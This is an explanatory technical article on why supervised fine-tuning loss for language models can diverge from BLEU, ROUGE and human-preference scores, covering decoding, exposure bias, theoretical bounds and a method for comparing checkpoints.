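# When training loss and evaluation disagree: likelihood fine-tuning and BLEU, ROUGE and human preference

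## What fine-tuning optimises and what evaluation measures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of an input and a reference output, such as a French sentence and its English translation, or a news article and its summary. The reference is usually written by a person, and training raises the probability the model assigns to it. In evaluation, the model produces its own translation or summary, and a task metric or a human reader scores it.

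Training loss and evaluation scores often improve together, as developers hope, because a model that gives good references a high probability tends to produce decent text. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this. Machine translation researchers were already working on this mismatch in the early 2000s.

### Probability, one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input *x* and the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text *y* is the product of these conditional probabilities, as Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, set out:

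$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it.

Suppose a model is translating the French sentence *le chat était assis sur le tapis*, the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", and each word is one token. If the model gives the six reference words, in order, the probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 (invented for this example), the reference as a whole has probability 0.054.

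Multiplying hundreds of such numbers soon gives something vanishingly small, so training uses logarithms. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the reference, on average over the dataset *D* of inputs and references $y^*$:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

In the example, the sum is 2.91 with natural logarithms, or 0.49 per token. The word "sat" contributes 1.20 of that because the model gave it the lowest probability.

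*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) uses an equivalent form of the same loss that makes the target explicit. At every position, the target distribution puts probability 1 on the reference token and 0 on every other token in the vocabulary. The loss measures how far the model's distribution is from this target.

Likelihood training pushes down a near-synonym of the reference token according to its probability, regardless of its meaning. Ren and colleagues show that training pushes the reference token's raw score up by one minus its probability, and every other token's score down by that token's own probability. Suppose the reference has "sat", and the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.3 and "lay" 0.32. Then "sat" gets an upward push of 0.7, and "lay" takes nearly half of the matching downward push. An absurd word such as "galaxy" takes almost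 none, because its probability was already close to zero.

This does less harm when there is plenty of data. Other translators will have written "lay" in similar sentences, so the training updates partly cancel, and a model that minimised the loss perfectly would match the whole distribution of human references. Real models fall well short of this, and most fine-tuning datasets have only one reference for each input.

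In the loss, the context at each position is always the *reference* prefix. When training computes the probability of "on", the words before it are "the cat sat", even if the model would have chosen "lay" instead of "sat". Researchers call this teacher forcing. Its advantages are that the correct next token is always available and training needs no generated text. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, credit it with making SFT efficient and stable, but object that it leaves the model no room to explore. Outside training there is no reference prefix, so the model must continue from its own words, including any errors. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is one of the possible causes of disagreement discussed in the next section.

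### From probabilities to a text

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and decoding uses those probabilities to produce a single output.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. With "lay" at 0.32 and "sat" at 0.30, it picks "lay" and cannot change that choice later. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. A beam of two would keep both "the cat lay" and "the cat sat". If "on" then has probability 0.8 after "sat" but only 0.5 after "lay", the product of the probabilities from the third word on is 0.24 with "sat" and 0.16 with "lay", so "sat" moves ahead. As Neubig and Watanabe (2016) point out in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, beam search can still prune the candidate that the model would score highest.

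Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so this model would write "lay" about a third of the time. A temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are drawn.

The choice of decoder can change a score as much as a change of training method. *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization* (Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2017) lists results on a standard German–English test set, with BLEU (defined below) on a scale of 0 to 100. A likelihood-trained baseline from earlier work by Bahdanau and colleagues scored 25.82 with greedy decoding and 27.56 with beam search, a gain of 1.74 points with the same weights and loss. In that earlier work, adding reinforcement learning to the training objective raised the greedy score to 27.49, a gain of 1.67. The effect of decoding varies, though. Koyamada and colleagues' own baseline, which used the same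 kind of network, scored higher with greedy decoding and gained only 0.30 from beam search.

### BLEU and ROUGE

The two most familiar metrics for generated text both count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU, which came out of IBM in 2001, starts from precision: of the n-grams in the output, what share also occurs in the reference? Repeats count only as often as the reference contains them, so an output of "the" seven times over scores 2/7 against "the cat sat on the mat", and not 7/7. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these precisions for *n* from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

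$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the precision for n-grams of length *n*, *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. Without the brevity penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE, the usual family of metrics for summarisation, turns the fraction around. It divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the *reference*:

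$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the reference that the output also contains}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE measures recall, which suits tasks where the main worry is missing content. Many toolkits now report the harmonic mean of recall and precision instead. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

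The output "the cat lay on the mat" differs from the reference "the cat sat on the mat" only in its verb, so five of its six words match. Three of its five two-word sequences match ("the cat", "on the" and "the mat"), as does one of its four three-word sequences ("on the mat"), but none of its three four-word sequences does. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these four precisions, so the single zero makes the score 0. ROUGE is much higher, with 5/6 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 3/5 for ROUGE-2.

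The zero is partly an artefact of scoring a single sentence. BLEU was designed to score a whole corpus. It adds up matches and totals over the test set before dividing, and over a few thousand sentences some four-word sequences will match. For single sentences, Neubig and Watanabe describe a common fix, BLEU+1, which adds one to the numerator and denominator of every fraction for n-grams longer than one word. The example then scores about 0.49. They also warn that averaging BLEU+1 over sentences approximates corpus BLEU poorly. This is a problem for any training method that has to score outputs one at a time.

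Two more candidates make the trouble with word overlap plainer. ROUGE here is recall.

| Output | BLEU | BLEU+1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat lay on the mat | 0 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| the cat sat on the hat | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| a feline was sitting on the rug | 0 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Anyone who reads French would accept the third output, which is a little stiffly worded, and reject the second, in which the cat is on a hat. But all four columns rank the second above the third. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) criticises BLEU more generally for giving no partial credit, so that a synonym scores no higher than a random word. Having several references per input reduces the problem, but most test sets have only one.

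Learned metrics try to get past this by training a model to predict human quality ratings. COMET and MetricX are the best known in translation. Such a model typically takes the source, the output and often a reference, and returns a number. Because it compares learned representations instead of spellings, it may treat "feline" as close to "cat". The other option is to ask people either to rate an output on a scale or to choose between two outputs for the same input. From here on, "human preference" means that choice between two outputs. Preference is the usual measure for instruction following, where a question can have many good answers that share hardly any words. Automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use a language model as the judge to save money. A later section discusses how well these measures track what people actually think.

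### The two objectives side by side

Write *s* for whatever score the evaluation uses. SFT then maximises the first of these quantities, while evaluation with sampled outputs estimates the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\log p(y^*\mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(y,y^*)\big]$$

Fine-tuning optimises a log-probability, while evaluation measures the quality of a text. Koyamada and colleagues call this the objective score discrepancy. Fine-tuning also uses only the reference texts, while evaluation uses only the model's own outputs, a difference they call the sampling distribution discrepancy. Evaluation also depends on the decoding method, which plays no part in the fine-tuning objective. With greedy or beam search, the inner average over outputs in the evaluation formula reduces to the score of one chosen output.

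The cat example shows how loosely training loss and BLEU can be related. Moving 0.02 of probability from "lay" to "sat" gives "sat" 0.32 and "lay" 0.30. The total loss falls by 0.065, about 0.01 per token, which would be too small to see on a training curve, but greedy decoding now reproduces the reference and the sentence's BLEU rises from 0 to 1. If "sat" and "lay" instead keep their original probabilities, raising "on" from 0.8 to 0.95 and the second "the" from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.27, about four times as much, without changing the greedy output.

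The standard way to raise an expected score is a policy gradient, which samples outputs from the model and makes each more probable in proportion to its score. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that the SFT gradient can be rewritten in this form. The reward is 1 if an output matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, so "the cat lay on the mat" scores 0, the same as gibberish. The update is also weighted by one over the model's probability for the output. This weight is about 18 in the cat example and becomes enormous for a long reference to which the model assigns a low probability. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to it. They present the rewriting only as a theoretical lens, since actual SFT never samples outputs, but it shows that SFT rewards only the exact reference, whereas evaluation gives graded scores to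 other outputs too.

Even when the expected score is the real goal, training on it from the start is difficult, mainly because it gives an untrained model almost nothing to learn from. A translation model chooses among more than 10,000 tokens at every step and typically gets a score only when the sentence is complete. As Koyamada and colleagues explain, a model with little ability produces few high-scoring samples, so there is little to reinforce. Likelihood training provides a usable signal at every token from the first step, so methods that optimise the score directly nearly always start from a likelihood-trained model.

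Wang and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on whether the difference in objectives matters much for a modern model that is already competent. They used the same kind of data as SFT, prompts with reference responses, but had the model generate eight responses to each prompt. They rewarded each response for its similarity in meaning to the reference, measured by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of the two texts). The references still defined success, but the training scored the model's own text and gave credit for near-misses. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and 100,000 examples, SFT reached a 21.01% win rate on AlpacaEval, the reward-based training reached 26.34%, and SFT followed by the reward-based training reached 30.73%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two methods ran on different training software with different learning rates. Still, a gap of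 that size with the same references suggests that the objective matters, and not only the data.

### Tuning on BLEU, and the return of the problem

Machine translation researchers addressed this mismatch before the field adopted neural networks. Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of a few components, such as phrase translation probabilities, a language model for fluency and a penalty on length. Engineers estimated the components from counts in large collections of translated text, without using BLEU. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) proposed setting the weights by directly minimising the evaluation's error measure, such as one minus BLEU, on a development set.

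BLEU was hard to optimise because it changes in jumps. A small change in a weight usually leaves every output the same, so there is no slope to follow. Och's method finds where the jumps can occur. The system first lists its best candidate translations for each development sentence. When one weight varies and the others stay fixed, each candidate's total score is a straight line. The top candidate can change only where two lines cross, so BLEU is constant between crossings. The algorithm finds all the crossings, computes the error in each interval, sets the weight to a value in the interval with the lowest error, and moves on to another weight. The system then translates the development set again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats the process.

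Looking back over twelve years of such work, Neubig and Watanabe judged direct error minimisation to be perhaps the most commonly used loss in the systems of the time. They also noted that the error surface is not convex and that the search becomes difficult as the number of weights grows. The method could handle a dozen weights, but a neural translation model has millions. The neural systems that replaced statistical ones around the middle of the 2010s went back to maximising likelihood, which provides a smooth gradient for every parameter at once.

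The old mismatch between likelihood training and evaluation metrics returned, but it now affected the whole model instead of a handful of weights. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues returned to the problem by training neural models on BLEU and ROUGE with reinforcement learning. Likelihood training still comes first, however. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe for present-day language models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) precedes training on human preferences or on automatically checkable answers.

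## Why a lower loss can come with a worse score

Choosing the model with the lower loss can mean choosing the one that is right less often. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and at every position one is right and the other is wrong. Model P always gives the right token a probability of 0.45. Its loss is −ln 0.45, or 0.80 per token, but greedy decoding always picks the wrong token, which has a probability of 0.55. Model Q gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at half of the positions and 0.1 at the other half. Its loss is higher, at 1.20 per token (the average of 0.11 and 2.30), but greedy decoding picks the right token half the time.

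Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest probability. If Q's probabilities moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, every greedy output would stay the same, but the loss would drop to 0.71, below P's. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, P would be right 45% of the time and Q 50%, so most of the difference in score comes from always taking the top token.

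Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out the general case for two tokens. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the two always rank models the same way.) If a model's top choice always has probability *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, then

$$\text{loss} = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

With *c* at 0.9, as in Q, accuracy has to exceed 68% for the loss to fall below P's. In general, a model that becomes more confident also has to become more accurate, or selection by loss will reject it. Veličković and colleagues also followed many checkpoints of a model that was learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A shift between training and test data was a major cause of bad selections by loss.

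With a real vocabulary and longer texts, there are several more ways for loss and score to part.

### Near misses and nonsense

Suppose two models both give "sat" a probability of 0.3 in "the cat sat on the mat", but one puts the remaining 0.7 on "lay" and the other puts it on "galaxy". Both have a loss of 1.20 at that position, and their losses would differ only if there were other references, some of them with "lay". But a human reader would see the difference in sampled text at once, because the first model always gives an acceptable word, while the second writes "the cat galaxy" seven times in ten.

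The same thing happens with whole sentences. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Take It Literally*, give the pair "a cat is on the red blanket" and "on the red blanket there is a cat". If one is the reference, a model that strongly favours the other gets a high loss from the first word on. To test how sensitive the loss is, Liu and colleagues kept a translation model fixed and shuffled, repeated or blanked out words in the target text. The loss rose steeply after only a few edits. Some rise is reasonable, since shuffling makes a sentence worse, so the test is better evidence that the loss depends on exact wording than that it unfairly penalises good paraphrases.

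### Forward KL and poor references

Let *q* be the distribution that the references come from and *p* the model's distribution, with the input left out to keep the notation short. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

*H(q)*, the entropy of the references, doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss means minimising the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, known as forward KL. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is very asymmetric. The ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an output that has probability under the references. But an output with no probability under the references contributes zero, however much probability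 the model gives it. It raises the loss only by leaving the model less probability for other outputs.

Suppose human translators write "sat" half the time, "lay" half the time and "galaxy" never. One model gives the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.92 and 2.31. The second model's loss is higher because it gives so little probability to "lay", but the first model writes "galaxy" twenty times as often. Ren and colleagues describe this as putting recall before precision, because training rewards a model for covering what people write and does little to discourage what they would never write.

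The chance of sampling at least one bad token grows with the length of the text. If 1% of the probability at each position is on bad tokens, about 63% of 100-token texts sampled from the full distribution will contain at least one. This is one reason developers often sample only from the *k* most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches *p* (top-p).

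Likelihood training also pushes a model to cover bad references. If 5% of the summaries in a dataset break off mid-sentence, the model with the lowest possible loss will break off 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues give the example of a reference that repeats a word by accident. The model has to copy the mistake to get a low loss, and a grammatical version of the sentence gets a high loss.

Training on rewards is related to the opposite direction, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), which weights every output by how often the *model* produces it. Koyamada and colleagues show this for a target distribution that gives higher-reward outputs more probability. Fitting the model to that target by likelihood minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness minimises reverse KL. A model that matched the target exactly would minimise both, but no model does in practice, so the results often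 differ. In their German–English experiments, an equal mixture of the two directions reached 28.02 BLEU with greedy decoding, against 27.50 for pure forward KL on the same target and 27.96 for ordinary likelihood training. These differences are too small to be more than weak evidence about which direction is better.

### One token among many

The loss weights every token equally, but some tokens matter more to readers than others. Suppose a 40-token safety instruction contains the word "not". One model gives "not" a probability of 0.9. Another gives it 0.4 and gives a slightly higher probability to the word that would come next if "not" were left out, so greedy decoding drops the negation. The second model's loss on "not" is 0.81 higher than the first's, which adds 0.02 to its average loss per token. If its loss is just 0.03 lower on each of the other 39 tokens, its total loss is lower than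 the first model's, even though its output instructs people to do the dangerous thing.

Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for the task of copying a string of bits. Their result covers Transformers that predict text left to right and use common kinds of position encoding. If such a model can copy some pattern confidently at every length, it must copy some other strings wrongly even as its average loss on them approaches its average loss on the pattern. If it is completely certain on the pattern, its loss on the failures tends to zero. They compared strings of 0s with the same strings with a 1 at the end, using a small model they had trained and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed while the perplexities on the two kinds of string moved closer together, though the Gemma results were noisy. The training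 gradient on the failed strings also vanishes, so further likelihood training hardly corrects the error.

The mismatch between loss and score in that proof comes mostly from averaging, and measuring the loss on fewer, better-chosen tokens would reduce it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses a similar check on sentences with an ambiguous reading. It compares a correct prompt with an incorrect one and measures how much of the difference in perplexity falls on the few pivotal tokens that decide the meaning. A model can prefer the correct version for the wrong reason, which a single average over the whole prompt would not reveal.

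### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

Unlike the causes above, which would exist even if a model only predicted the next token of human text, exposure bias arises only when the model generates text. The model then continues from its own output, and one mistake can lead to a context that training never covered.

The worst-case argument comes from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn a task by copying an expert. A self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers may drift slightly, and then it faces a view of the road that no good driver ever recorded. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, carry the analysis over to language. Let ε be the average error per step on reference prefixes and *T* the number of tokens. The total extra error in generation, called regret, then lies between two bounds:

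$$T\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The lower bound describes errors that don't affect later tokens. The upper bound allows for a model that never recovers from an error. At each of *T* steps, the model has a chance of about ε of making an error, and each error can ruin up to *T* tokens. With one error per thousand tokens and a 200-token text, the lower bound is 0.2 wrong tokens and the upper bound is 40. A model that got everything wrong after its first error would average about 19.

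This argument is often confused with a simpler one. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that if every token has an error probability *e*, the chance of a fully correct text of *n* tokens is (1−*e*)ⁿ, or 37% for a thousand tokens at one error per thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any single error makes the text incorrect, so it doesn't include exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes both assumptions, arguing that a model can look back over its own text and that only a small set of key tokens has long-range consequences. If 50 of the thousand tokens are key, the same error rate gives a 95% chance of getting all 50 right.

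The quadratic bound is harder to dismiss because it can't be improved in general. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trace it to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who showed that a problem with only three states can reach it. But that analysis counts mistakes per step. The log loss summed over tokens is the negative log-probability of the whole text, so making it small brings the model's distribution over complete texts closer to the expert's. Foster and colleagues prove that with this loss, the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with length. Their result requires that the model class include the expert and have limited complexity, as when one network handles every position, and that the range of the total score not grow with length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitation worse. Small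 language generation experiments mostly agreed, though the results were less clear.

### Why matching the distribution would be enough

The best defence of likelihood training is that if a model matched the true distribution of good outputs for every input, a decoder could use it to calculate each candidate's expected score on any metric and choose the best. Training wouldn't need to use the metric. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which a later section covers, is the practical version of this idea. In the two-token example, too, a model that matched the true distribution would have a loss of 0 and a perfect score. Loss and score disagree there only because P and Q are both far from that distribution.

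Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the argument in exact form, building on Foster and colleagues. Let *s* be any quality score between 0 and 1, *q* the distribution of references and *p̂* the model that likelihood training selects from *n* examples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[s] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - D_H(\hat p, q), \qquad D_H^2(\hat p, q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

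$D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. The second inequality holds with probability 1−δ, as long as the true distribution is among those models. Quadrupling the data halves the bound on the gap, and text length does not appear in the bound. The guarantee applies to every bounded score at once, including BLEU and a human reader's verdict. But it only ensures that sampled outputs are about as good, on average, as the references, which may be mediocre.

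Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the true distribution is *not* among the available models, likelihood training can pick a model whose squared distance from the truth grows in proportion to sequence length, even though a much closer model was available. Any objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. A different statistical method avoids it in principle but is computationally impractical. They mention that the problem may arise when a weaker student is trained on a powerful teacher's text, which is now a common way to make fine-tuning data.

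Even when a model's distribution is perfect, the best way to decode depends on the metric. Suppose 40% of good translators produce one sentence, and the other 60% split equally among three versions of an unrelated sentence that differ from each other by a word. Under an exact-match metric, the 40% sentence is the best answer. If the metric gives 0.8 for a near match and nothing for an unrelated sentence, any of the three versions has an expected score of 0.52, against 0.40 for the most common sentence. Trauger and Tewari (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*. Given the true next-token probabilities, random sampling is right for imitating human text, while only decoders that always choose a best answer can minimise errors in n-grams. No polynomial-time decoder can minimise those errors for every distribution. They also simulated small random processes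 with known probabilities. Even on short sequences with sharply peaked distributions, greedy decoding failed to find the sequence with the fewest expected token errors about 10% of the time.

It is hard to tell from a model's loss how close the model is to the ideal. Suppose one good answer in a thousand uses a word that never appears in the training data, and the model gives that answer probability zero. The expected loss is then infinite, yet the model is fine for the other 999. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of example. It measures coverage by how often a reference response is at least *N* times less likely under the model than under the data, which roughly indicates whether *N* samples will contain a good answer. In a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage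 was the better predictor of success with many samples. The paper also proves that likelihood training improves coverage as a by-product, and faster than it improves the loss, so the loss can be a poor measure of how much training has helped.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why reinforcement learning beats likelihood training in practice, even though passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the model being trained creates none. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can therefore learn to judge from limited data, which narrows the search for a good generator. On this account, likelihood training falls short because data and computation are limited.

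The defence of likelihood training holds up well in theory, and it identifies four reasons a lower loss may not improve the score: too little data, a model that can't represent the truth, flawed references, or a decoder that doesn't suit the metric. None of these ever goes away completely, so a lower loss still can't guarantee a better score. In theory, the error from exposure bias may not grow with length at all or may grow severely, depending on how well the model fits, and developers can only find out which case applies by measuring it.

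### Measuring exposure bias

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether exposure bias is serious. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue either human text or its own. If exposure bias were serious, human prefixes should have helped a lot, and longer ones should have helped more. Human prefixes improved automatic scores by about 1% at most, with no clear trend from 20 to 60 tokens, and longer prefixes gave similar results. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context, and neither gap clearly grew with prefix length.

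The model could even recover from a corrupted prefix. Shuffling the prefix's words made BLEU 6–10% worse, but the effect faded as the model generated more text. He et al. called this self-recovery and concluded that the field may have overestimated exposure bias. They also acknowledged that a model that ignored its context entirely would easily pass their test.

Arora and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, complete 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia stood in for the true distribution. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of length. Perplexity on reference text missed this, because it tracks the error per step and not what builds up afterwards. The size of the effect depended heavily on decoding:

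| Decoding (same GPT-2 weights) | Error beyond the no-accumulation level | Share of repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text had a repetition score of 0.03. Arora and colleagues argue that accumulated error must explain the differences in quality, since the error per step is the same in every row. But greedy decoding would produce unusual prefixes even from a perfect model, because people don't write the most probable word every time. Sampling at temperature 1 is the fairer test, and its figure of 39% is still large. Another weakness is that the model standing in for the truth learned from clean articles, so it may also be unreliable after an unusual prefix.

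The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Arora and colleagues found their worst results with deterministic decoding and texts of several hundred tokens, while He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling and short texts. Exposure bias seems to have done little harm to short, sampled text from models of that period, and considerably more to long text generated with greedy or beam search.

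In translation, the test domain also matters. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other domains, including film subtitles and the Koran. They counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like text from a medicine leaflet. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of outputs on medical text and 33–35% on the other domains.

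To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of random medical sentences of the same length. Outside the medical domain, the model assigned clearly higher probability to the correct translation only in the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely, so the probabilities could not correct an output that had started badly. This also explains why a wider beam can hurt. With more candidates, a hallucination is more likely to remain in the beam after the first few tokens, and it may then outscore the correct translation on the rest. Increasing the beam size from 4 to 50 raised hallucinations from 33% to 39% and cut BLEU from 11.2 to 9.4.

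Minimum risk training, which scores the model's own samples and so avoids teacher forcing, reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% at 4 beams, though most remained. BLEU on medical text hardly changed, which suggests that a developer who tests only on familiar data could miss the benefit. But the method also adds BLEU to the training objective, so some of the reduction may come from that change rather than from fixing exposure bias.

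### Evidence from large models

All of those models were very small by current standards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that the problem remains: a model that has drifted doesn't detect its error and keeps reasoning from it. More recent experiments support part of this claim.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers. At each turn, the models received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got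 worse as the share of errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were doing what next-token training teaches, which is to continue a text the way it began. A history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. If they are right, making models larger won't by itself remove the effect. This isn't quite the same as the exposure bias described in the older papers, where an unfamiliar prefix leads to bad predictions and a better model should cope better.

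Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the task right. Their reasoning also never referred back to the old answers, which may have helped, since deleting the history helped ordinary models. The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests of AI agents.

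*From Architecture to Output* (2026), a study of factual answers, gives less reason for optimism about reasoning models. It took answers in which a model had committed to a wrong fact, replaced that fact and let the model continue. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the pattern held for a reasoning model as well as two conventional ones. Without this intervention, the models corrected themselves in none of 111 cases. But whether the replacement was true made no detectable difference, with 54.6% of the continuations free of errors in one condition and 60.8% in the other. The models hadn't known these facts, so a true statement may have helped them no more than a false one.

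## Checking whether loss predicts the score on a given task

A developer can check whether loss tracks quality on a task by comparing saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from a single fine-tuning run. The developer ranks the checkpoints by loss and by the quality of their outputs, then sees whether the two rankings match.

1. Set aside two groups of examples that the model won't train on, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for reporting the final result.
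2. Train for longer than seems necessary, and save a checkpoint at least once per epoch (a full pass over the training data).
3. Compute each checkpoint's average loss per token on the first group, counting only the tokens of the response.
4. Have every checkpoint generate outputs for the same inputs, with the decoding method and length limit that users will get.
5. Score the outputs with the task metric.
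6. Ask people to compare outputs on a random sample of the inputs, without telling them which checkpoint wrote which.
7. Rank the checkpoints by loss, by metric and by human judgement, and compare the three rankings.

It also helps to test an ability that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to change, because neither the loss nor the task score measures whether the model still has it.

*Don't stop me now* (2026) calls training to the end and then choosing a checkpoint post-hoc selection. Early stopping, the common alternative, ends the run once a criterion such as validation loss stops improving, so there are no later checkpoints to choose from. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be worse than the final checkpoint of a run planned to finish there. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised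 Fine-Tuning*, avoided this problem by training a separate model for each number of epochs, which gives a cleaner comparison but takes more compute.

### Comparing the rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose a run produces the five checkpoints below (the numbers are invented). The win rate is how often people prefer each checkpoint's output to that of a fixed rival.

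| Epoch | Held-out loss | Rank by loss | Win rate | Rank by win rate | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 5 | 41% | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2 | 46% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1 | 49% | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 52% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 4 | 51% | 2 | 4 |

With *n* checkpoints, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{5 \times 24} = 0.2$$

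A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Five checkpoints in random order would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so even a fairly high value is weak evidence with so few checkpoints.

A high correlation can also mislead. Suppose the developer had saved five more checkpoints during the first epoch, each better than the one before on both measures but all worse than the five in the table. The sum of squared differences would still be 16, but *n* would be 10 and the correlation would rise to 0.90. Epoch 3 would still have the lowest loss, and people would still prefer epoch 4. It therefore helps to report how much win rate is lost by choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, which here is 3 points. A win rate from 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 points, so that gap could be due to chance.

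The direction of each measure late in the run suggests what is happening and which checkpoint to keep:

| Loss | Metric | Human ratings | Likely meaning | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | rise | ordinary learning | the latest, and train longer |
| rises | falls | fall | ordinary overfitting | one near the lowest loss |
| rises | rises | rise | growing overconfidence, but better outputs | the one people prefer, if other abilities have survived |
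| falls | falls | fall | the model is fitting details of the references that don't matter, or the decoding doesn't suit it | the one people prefer, after trying other decoding |
| either | rises | fall | the metric is a poor measure of this task | the one people prefer |
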